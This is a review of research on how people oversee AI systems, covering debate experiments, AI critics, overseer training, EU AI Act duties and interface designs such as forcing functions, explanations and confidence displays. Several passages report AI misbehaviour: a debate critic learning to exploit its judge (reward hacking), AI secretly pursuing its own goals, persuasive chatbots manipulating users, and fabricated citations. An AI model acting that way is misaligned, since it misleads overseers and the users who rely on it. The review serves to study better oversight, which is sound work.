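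In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each AI tries to win, so it has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. They hoped that exposing a false position would be easier than defending it consistently, which would give the AI with the right answer an advantage.

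### Does debate help human judges?

Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. Two recent experiments made this comparison with human judges.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical of those views. Judges could question the AIs between rounds of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person judged only one debate, and about half began with a false general belief about its topic.

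| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved judges' accuracy in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct answer in the COVID-19 experiment, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time.

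The gains from debate are still modest. Judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues chose between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% they could expect from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the adviser group, perhaps by chance, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean.

The comparison also favours debate because it sets debate against an adviser that is wrong half the time. A more realistic alternative is an AI that gives its own best answer, as in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues. In their first experiment, half the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the AI's own answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall (73% compared with 69%). Debate may therefore be most useful where an AI's mistakes are frequent or especially serious.

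Earlier results were mixed too. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate has helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise it has not consistently done better than letting judges answer directly.

### Do knowledge, prior beliefs and confidence change the benefit?

There is little evidence on whether subject expertise helps people judge a debate, because the experiments mostly recruited non-experts. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who reported medical, legal or constructed-language experience did not give significantly higher probabilities to the right answers than other participants. But the researchers recorded experience only as yes or no, and they did not test whether it made the research questions more useful.

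Prior beliefs may affect how much more debate helps people than a single adviser does. In the COVID-19 experiment, people with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, while sceptics were 5 points more accurate. This difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .13). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The difference arose because a single adviser made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate.

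People who are very sure of a wrong answer seem harder to correct. After a debate about COVID-19, judges corrected 62% of their initial mistakes when their confidence had been low, 50% when moderate and 33% when high. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained about 4 percentage points more from debate, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Judges' confidence after a debate was more informative. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 61% of verdicts after the debate were right across the debate and group-discussion conditions. Of the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right. A developer could train an AI on only these more reliable verdicts, but would have to discard almost three-quarters of all verdicts.

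Another way to use judges' confidence is to combine their votes and give more weight to the more confident judges. When Carro and colleagues did this, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Judges who discussed the debate with one another did not become more accurate.

### Does the overseer just end up trusting a second AI?

One objection to critiques and debates is that the overseer still can't do the task herself. If she accepts an output because a second AI found nothing wrong with it, she is just trusting the second AI instead of the first.

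The main reply is that judging a dispute can be easier than solving the task. When an AI critic gives an example of the scheduling function failing, the programmer can run the example instead of trusting the critic. If the critic is wrong, the function will give the right result and she can dismiss the complaint. In a debate, she doesn't have to trust either side as long as one of them will point out the other's errors in a form she can check. She still needs to know enough Python to understand the example, so her background matters even when the AI is the better programmer.

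This reply is less convincing when no simple check can settle the dispute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research into whether an AI is secretly pursuing its own goals, where a judge might have to decide how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to the behaviour of another. Breaking the problem into smaller questions helps only if those questions are easier to judge, and even experts are likely to disagree on some of them.

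The reply also assumes that the second AI will catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers and a second AI misses 10% of them at random, leaving 10. If the second AI is instead prone to the same mistake as the first on half of the wrong answers, it will miss those 50 and perhaps 10% of the rest, leaving 55 that the overseer sees with no objection raised.

Shared mistakes seem to be common. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined groups of AI judges that voted on which of two outputs was better. On one benchmark, errors among copies of the same model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated. Groups of models from different developers also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

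An AI critic may also learn to persuade the judge instead of finding real faults. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that debate made a model less likely to exploit its weaker judge, and that an extra round of debate could make up for weakening the judge further. But it warns that the critic may learn to exploit the judge's errors if there are no limits on the debaters.

Letting a weaker AI make the final judgment would remove the human bottleneck, but results so far are inconsistent. In tests by Carro and colleagues, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered that of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%.

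## Can training improve the checking itself, and not only the confidence?

An overseer needs some skill of her own even to test the faults that a second AI points out, so employers have reason to train people as well as give them tools. Training can try to change quite different things:

- Plain instruction to be careful should make people check more, or object more readily. It cannot teach them what to look for.
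- Teaching people how AI works should help them predict where an output is likely to be wrong.
- Exposure to the AI's errors should show people that it does fail, and what its failures look like.
- Feedback on calibration should bring people's confidence closer to how often they are right.
- Practice in verification should teach people how to find evidence that an output is wrong, such as the input that makes a function fail.

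Any of these could make people feel more capable without making them better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. To test this, researchers have to compare trained and untrained people and measure more than their opinions, but few have done both.

### Telling people to be careful

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of instruction on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, an AI dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Each time, the researchers had made the dashboard overrate two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrate one whose degree it had failed to recognise.

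All participants read an explanation of how the dashboard worked. Some, chosen at random, also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Others read instead that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
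|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of the decision (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who read the warning checked more, but not always where they could find the planted errors. For the first job, they opened significantly more of the detailed pages. For the second, the only significant increase was in how much they read of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which could not reveal the errors. They did not choose significantly better applicants for either job, but they rated their own decisions higher.

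The self-rating partly measured effort, which had increased, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that training raised confidence without raising detection. Two of the four questions behind the rating were about whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked.

The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Across all participants, the number of detailed pages opened correlated at 0.49 with the number of correct choices for the first job. If opening pages caused the better choices, opening seven more should add about 0.25 correct choices, and the warned group did make 0.29 more. But with about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared for the second job.

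The notice of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so the notice may have added little.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger appeal to scepticism. In four small experiments with 131 people in total, participants either sorted geometric shapes into two groups by a hidden rule or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They worked alone first, then in a later session with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They also told some participants to stay cautious, trust their intuition about errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

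Telling participants to be sceptical did not help. Advice improved participants' ability to tell the two types of image apart by a d' of 0.85 among those told to be sceptical and 0.89 among the others. Correct advice helped the sceptical group less (1.4 compared with 1.5), and wrong advice hurt them about as much as the others. Only one of the four experiments showed the expected benefit. The paper's abstract describes the overall result as a worsening, but its discussion describes it as no change, with a small tendency to get worse.

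Telling participants to be sceptical barely changed what they did. They disagreed with 55.8% of the wrong advice and 14.9% of the right advice, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% for the other participants. If each disagreement counts as a flag, their ability to tell wrong advice from right (d′) was about 1.19, compared with 1.17. The instruction may have had little effect because both groups had heard that the AI could make errors, or because the effect of one paragraph read at the start wore off over 216 images.

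Participants who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32) but also gained less from right advice (−0.26). One would expect this if distrust mainly makes people more likely to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong.

### Teaching people how AI works

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a tutorial in which people learn about language models by pretending to be one. Participants go through three stages of a model's training: predicting the next word, imitating example answers, and choosing the response that a reward model would score higher. A wrong choice raises an error score on the screen. Some examples show how a model can produce stereotypes, manipulation or emotional appeals.

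The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a hotel it had marked as "featured".

People who had used LLMimic rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. They also had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot tried to get them to do, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65% lower. If half of the video group had given in, a 42% reduction in odds would mean that about 37% of the LLMimic group did.

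Fan and colleagues measured a decision as well as a self-rating, which is better evidence than most literacy courses have. Their result also partly addresses a concern from Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, in which people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, because a short introduction did not make Fan and colleagues' participants more easily swayed by the AI.

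But people can become more resistant to persuasion without getting better at detecting errors. Persuasion became less successful in all three scenarios, including the appeal for a real charity, where agreeing was hardly a mistake, so people may just have become more willing to refuse.

Fan and colleagues think participants had become more discerning. Among those who gave money, the LLMimic group gave more than the video group to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot that begged without a reason ($43 compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused. In a fairer test, the chatbot would make both good and bad recommendations, and researchers would count how many of each people followed.

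People who understand AI may also fail to use what they know. *From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety* (2026), a study from Flinders University in Australia, surveyed 311 university students and found a modest positive relationship between their AI literacy and their scores on a scale of safe AI use. The scale covers vigilance about information, keeping control of one's own thinking and recovering from AI failures. The study did not train any of the students.

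The researchers also interviewed 12 people with high AI literacy, who decided whether to verify AI outputs based on the stakes, their knowledge of the subject, the effort required and whether they would have to answer for the result. Some of this is sensible, since nobody can check everything. But people who check less when checking is hard will tend to miss the errors that are hardest to find. The study did not test whether participants could detect errors, so it cannot show whether highly literate users oversee AI better.

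### Letting people see the AI fail

Training by exposure to errors goes back to an experiment on industrial automation. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the aid fail on rare occasions during training, and they later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses than those who did not. The participants who followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who checked little.

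The training therefore had a clear effect on checking, but the experiment had too few people and too few false diagnoses to show reliably how many more errors the training would help people catch. The experiment also suggests that experiencing a failure affects people more than reading that failures happen, which fits the weak results for warnings.

Seeing an AI fail is not enough to improve people's checking if they don't learn which outputs were wrong. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, the advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, and then 90% again. The researchers expected participants to get better at rejecting wrong advice after the less accurate blocks. Participants' d' fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was poor, then returned to about 2.0, no higher than before. The researchers had not checked whether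 participants could recognise wrong advice. People who can't may see 30 errors without learning how to spot one.

A trainer who plants errors should therefore reveal them afterwards, and should also choose them carefully. If every planted error is obvious, trainees may learn to look only for obvious errors. If half the training outputs are wrong, trainees may flag far too many outputs when they return to a system that is wrong 2% of the time.

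### Feedback on one's own confidence

Calibration feedback is among the best-supported kinds of training for AI users. In the income-guessing experiment by Ma and colleagues, it made decisions more accurate and reduced under-reliance, though not over-reliance. But *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) points out that a trainer often needs 100 or more judgments from one person just to estimate how miscalibrated that person is.

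The researchers therefore tested whether people could learn calibration just by seeing an AI's stated confidence. They asked 300 novices to judge how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Participants first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. Next, they practised on images where an AI's judgment appeared after their own. Finally, they judged new images without feedback or AI judgments.

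All participants saw judgments from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers displayed those judgments in three ways. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw its original probabilities, which were closer to 50% than its accuracy justified because its developers had trained it on human judgments.

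Only the group that saw the hesitant probabilities became better calibrated, though its members were still overconfident at the end. Their expected calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points. The researchers also fitted a curve relating people's stated probabilities to how often they were right. On the group's average curve, ignoring a small general tilt towards one answer, a stated 90% corresponded to being right about 65% of the time at first and about 77% at the end.

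The likely reason is that the novices began very overconfident, with almost half of their answers at 10% or below or at 90% or above. An AI that expresses uncertainty shows such people that a capable judge can be unsure, while one that is nearly always certain gives them no reason to change. The same influence can do harm, because people's confidence also drifts towards that of an overconfident AI.

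The training improved confidence but not the ability to recognise blasts. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, from just under 70%, with no reliable difference between them. The researchers think people mostly became more cautious in general instead of learning which cells were hard to judge. An overseer who is only more cautious in general still doesn't know which of her verdicts to recheck.

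The final test also contained no AI outputs, so it did not measure oversight directly. This AI is wrong on 6% of images, so a novice who is right 70% of the time would do best to follow it nearly every time. Better calibration could help her accept that, but it would not enable her to catch the AI's errors.

### A 20-hour course for physicians

The most common failure in the coding-agent experiment was that people did not find the evidence that would expose an error. Practice in verification is the training that addresses this most directly. Participants did better after seeing which of their first solutions were wrong, though their confidence stayed high and ordinary practice may explain some of the gain.

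*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a much longer course. Their 20 hours of AI training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

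| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

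The averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include three cases where the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those three, wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases with errors. Under the same assumption, and using the unadjusted figures, physicians gave the right first-choice diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. They resisted the wrong advice more often than not, but the course clearly had not fully protected them from it.

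The trial cannot show whether the course helped, since every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians given the wrong advice might have done much worse, or just as well. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take the course or wait for it, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

The researchers attribute the fall in scores to automation bias, but a physician who receives a wrong recommendation also loses the help of a right one. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough idea of how much that help raises scores. In it, 58 physicians with similar training diagnosed up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

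That gain is about as large as the estimated loss from wrong advice, so physicians who received wrong advice may have done about as well as they would have without AI. The comparison is rough, because the two trials involved different physicians and the scores differed considerably even with sound advice. A group working the same cases without AI would have shown whether this was true.

The companion trial also suggests under-reliance. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it, so they must have left some of its good answers unused. Because the trial had no untrained group, it is unclear whether the course made the physicians more or less sceptical.

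The course left room for improvement. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who had also trained in AI reasoned better when the tool showed cues about how reliable each recommendation was.

### Can trainees tell whether they have improved, and do gains last?

Participants' opinions of a course are a poor guide to whether it improved their oversight, though employers often rely on them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports how 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did. They noticed that it had changed their minds, but their ratings did little to show whether the change was for the better. People who cannot tell when an AI has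 misled them are unlikely to know whether a course has made them harder to mislead.

There is hardly any evidence on whether the gains from training last. Fan and colleagues collected all their data over two days, and Kupfer and colleagues tested people minutes after they had read the instructions. The novices who became better calibrated took their final test at the end of the same experiment. An overseer may work for years with a system whose outputs are mostly right, with nothing to remind her of the training. The learned carelessness that Sterz and colleagues describe could undo the gains from a good course within weeks. To measure this, researchers would have to plant errors in people's ordinary work some months after the training.

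### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU AI Act deals with people's competence in three of its articles.

Article 4 covers AI literacy in general. The version adopted in 2024, which applied from February 2025, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. They must take into account people's knowledge, experience and training, and the setting in which they use the system. In 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on governments and the Commission itself to encourage such measures. The amending law entered into force in July 2026, so employers should work from the amended text rather than from guides to the 2024 version.

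Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, which include those used to select job applicants. Article 14 mainly concerns design, and requires providers to build a system so that its overseers can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

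None of the three articles sets a number of hours, a syllabus or a test, and no study here shows that a particular course makes overseers catch more wrong outputs while leaving correct ones alone. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is the easiest to meet formally, since a slide or a notice is enough. But the warning in the recruitment experiment increased checking without clearly improving decisions, and the notice about legal responsibility did not reliably increase checking.

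The EDPS argues that a system needs safeguards that stop it from operating beyond its limits, even when overseers know those limits. It adds that overseers may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if the recommendation turns out to have been right. Training won't remove that fear if the employer punishes people for wrong overrides, which is one reason Article 26 mentions authority alongside competence.

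An employer who wants evidence of competence beyond an attendance record can test overseers before and after the course, using both correct and incorrect outputs from the system they will oversee. The employer can then count the errors they catch and the correct outputs they wrongly flag.

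## Which interface designs help, and whom do they help?

An interface can affect how an overseer treats every output, even after her training has ended. Designers can ask for her own answer before showing her the AI's, display the AI's reasons or confidence, mark passages that look doubtful, or remind her to check the output.

In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, Marvin Braun and colleagues at Göttingen and Dresden asked participants to check information that an AI had extracted. In two online experiments, the researchers varied what participants learned before the task and how the screen presented information during it, respectively. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. An overseer's score therefore depends partly on the interface, so an employer who tests candidates on one interface can't assume that the results will hold on another.

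### Asking for the person's own answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that stops a person from quickly accepting an answer and makes her think about the case. The idea came from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis has the same purpose. In AI tools, the usual version hides the AI's answer until the person has given her own. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may anchor on it and look only for reasons to agree.

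Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw its suggestions immediately, while others used one of these designs:

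- They chose for themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their choice.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone.

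Asking overseers to answer before they see the AI's advice has limits. It can't help when the person makes the same mistake as the AI, and it may make her too attached to her own answer. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study answered first and then rejected most of the AI's correct advice. Answering first also requires the overseer to do the whole task herself, which is impractical for a programmer reviewing hundreds of lines of an agent's code. And in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, so any over-reliance those experiments found occurred despite this design.

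Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. On average, people with a high need for cognition benefited more from the forcing designs. A plausible reason is that people who are made to wait 30 seconds don't necessarily spend that time thinking. If so, forcing designs may do the least for the overseers who most need encouragement to think.

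Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on longer outputs. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans and carried it over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if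 it changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

People who examined the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered changes missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. An analysis that adjusted for the participants' traits and the task gave the opposite ranking, with the lowest accuracy among people who examined assumptions. It also reversed the ranking of the tasks, with higher accuracy on plans with errors than on plans without. Because every comparison flipped, a likely explanation is that the analysis estimated the odds of wrong feedback and the paper reported them as the odds of right feedback. In that case, examining assumptions would have roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with the control group. As published, the two analyses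 conflict, so the experiment is weak evidence for either design.

Ghosh and colleagues also recorded how familiar participants were with generative AI. For each additional point on the familiarity scale, the odds that participants changed their rating of an output's readiness after the forcing questions were 30% lower. More familiar participants may have judged better the first time or taken the questions less seriously. The researchers included familiarity as a separate influence and did not report whether any design worked better for familiar users. Nobody seems to have tested whether forcing helps people with more subject expertise or higher AI literacy. Experts might benefit more because they have a better answer of their own to compare with the AI's, but beginners may have more to gain from slowing down.

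*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises a different objection: forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision. A doctor who has to think before seeing the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia gets no help in weighing other diagnoses. The paper instead proposes support for evaluating the hypotheses a person is considering.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let overseers judge an output by the reasons behind it. But reading an explanation critically takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent. When they do, an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing.

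Whether an explanation helps depends largely on whether it makes the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Suppose an AI reports that a 60-page contract allows early termination. A lawyer can check this in a minute if the AI quotes the clause and gives the page. If it instead explains that the contract as a whole favours the tenant, she has to read all 60 pages to check, and she may accept the answer without doing so.

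*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on two tasks. In one experiment, 80 university students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six of the ten correctly. Each student saw the AI's answers in one of four forms. In the table, "recovery" means that the student chose the right answer when the AI was wrong.

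| LSAT questions | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovery from wrong AI answers | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With an explanation written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model-written explanations made students more likely both to accept the AI's right answers and to correct its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made them readier to agree with the AI, students should have corrected fewer wrong answers. Students with these explanations were also the only group to beat the 60% they could have scored by copying the AI, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

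The result depends on few cases. Each group had 20 students who each saw four wrong AI answers, so the gap in recovery between 47.5% and 27.5% is 16 answers out of 80. No group worked without AI, so students may have been able to answer some of the "recovered" questions anyway.

The same kind of explanation did not help with RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern of shapes. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten puzzles each, again with an AI that was right on six. Students who worked alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another. Students who saw model-written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities, though the differences in recovery narrowly missed significance (p = .055).

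The contrast may arise because an LSAT question is itself a written argument, so a reader can compare it directly with a written explanation. To check a written account of a visual pattern, she has to translate it back into shapes. But the experiments also used different AI systems. The explanations for the puzzles came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that solved only 10 of 16 puzzles in the researchers' test, and better explanations might have helped more.

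Another experiment with these puzzles separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but didn't raise their confidence. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

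This experiment is also one of the few to examine whether a design affects confident and unconfident people differently. In the 206 cases where a student's first answer differed from the AI's, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating, and 35.9% of the time when they had given it the highest. The link between low confidence and switching was about equally strong whether the explanation was written or a heat map. But with so few students, the link could be substantially stronger under either design, and the experiment compared only these two. The results also do not show that confident students judged better.

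There is even less evidence on technical background. Ehsan and colleagues found that people with an AI background trusted a robot's numerical explanations too much, but did not count how many errors these people made. Cohen and colleagues recruited science and technology students and did not report whether stronger reasoners gained more from explanations than weaker ones.

An interface can also show overseers the evidence itself. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers judged factual claims with an AI's help. Some saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, some saw an explanation of why it was uncertain, and others saw only a numerical uncertainty score. Everyone could open the documents the AI had used, and participants overwhelmingly named these as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. People who said they relied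 heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents. If an interface offers both, the overseers who trust the AI most may read only its explanations. These findings about usefulness are participants' own ratings, though, and people can find a document useful and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Displayed confidence

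Showing the AI's confidence can help an overseer decide where to spend her time only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and it often isn't. On the LSAT questions, the model frequently gave wrong answers a very high probability, and students who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answers.

Displaying an AI's confidence accurately is not enough. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. Displayed confidence should help people who can judge the cases the AI handles poorly. When software reports low confidence on an unusual scan, a radiologist who reads such scans well can use their own judgment instead, but a trainee who finds them difficult has no better judgment to rely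 on.

People may also misread stated probabilities. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, asked online workers how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing an AI's rain forecast, and how likely they were to approve a loan after seeing its forecast of repayment. Prospect theory holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. On the curve the researchers used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The researchers therefore exaggerated the calibrated probabilities to cancel out this distortion.

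Calibrating the AI's probabilities did not by itself bring people's decisions closer to its forecasts, but calibrating and then exaggerating them did. Participants reported the same trust whichever version they saw, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. For oversight, closer agreement with the forecasts means the AI has more influence, which is harmful when a forecast is wrong. An overseer who reads an exaggerated 90% literally would also expect too few errors.

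Some displays only change how readily people agree with the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedged wording made people less confident in AI answers and less likely to accept them, but did not make people more accurate. Showing the AI's overall accuracy can make people more likely to agree with it. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a cancer-detection task in which people who learned the AI's accuracy performed worse and became biased towards answering that cancer was present, which the researchers attributed to over-reliance.

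People can fail to make good use of even informative probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate answers in the RAVEN experiment would have been under a simple rule: accept the AI's answer when its most probable option is well above the next one, and otherwise keep the student's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the same probabilities. The researchers tested the rule afterwards on the same answers, so it might do less well on new puzzles. Still, the result suggests that the students did not know how to use the probabilities. AI literacy might help, but none of these experiments compared people with high and low literacy.

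### Highlighted passages

Highlighting shows overseers where to look, and most participants in the coding-agent experiment failed to look in the right place. It seems most useful when it marks a possible fault in what they are checking. The heat maps in the factory experiment did this, and workers overruled more of the AI's wrong predictions when they had them.

To make the heat maps for the RAVEN puzzles, the researchers blacked out one small square of the image at a time and measured how much the AI's score for its answer changed. Squares that changed the score a lot appeared in warm colours. Such a map shows what the AI's answer depended on but not where the answer might be wrong, because an AI can attend to the right shapes and still draw the wrong conclusion. Students with these maps were no more accurate than students who saw only the AI's answer.

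Highlighting can also make overseers more likely to miss problems in whatever it leaves unmarked. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the breast-screening readers Sánchez describes were less likely to find it than when they read without AI. Similarly, an overseer who checks three highlighted sentences in a generated report may skim the other forty. Overseers also need to know how to check whether a highlighted part is actually wrong, which may be why the factory workers did better than novices who saw the same heat maps.

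### Cues to verify

The easiest designs to add are a line of text that asks people to check the answer, or a list of sources they can use to check it. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an example to find which ones affect people's choices. The 1,417 German participants saw AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections and chose whether they would verify them. The researchers varied the disclaimer, the cited source, the topic and whether the content was true.

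Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to verify an answer. Highly credible sources made people less likely to verify, even when they did not particularly trust those sources. Already doubting the answer made people more likely to verify it.

Citations are meant to make an AI's answers easier to check, but a credible source can also give people a reason to skip checking. Checking less is reasonable if the source supports the answer. However, an AI can attribute a claim to a respectable newspaper that never made it, and readers will find out only if they open the article. Knor and colleagues measured what people said they would do, so the effect on actual checking could be smaller or larger.

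Another weakness of a standing disclaimer is that it appears on right and wrong answers alike. The visible test failures in the coding-agent experiment were more useful cues because each one showed that something was wrong with a particular piece of code.

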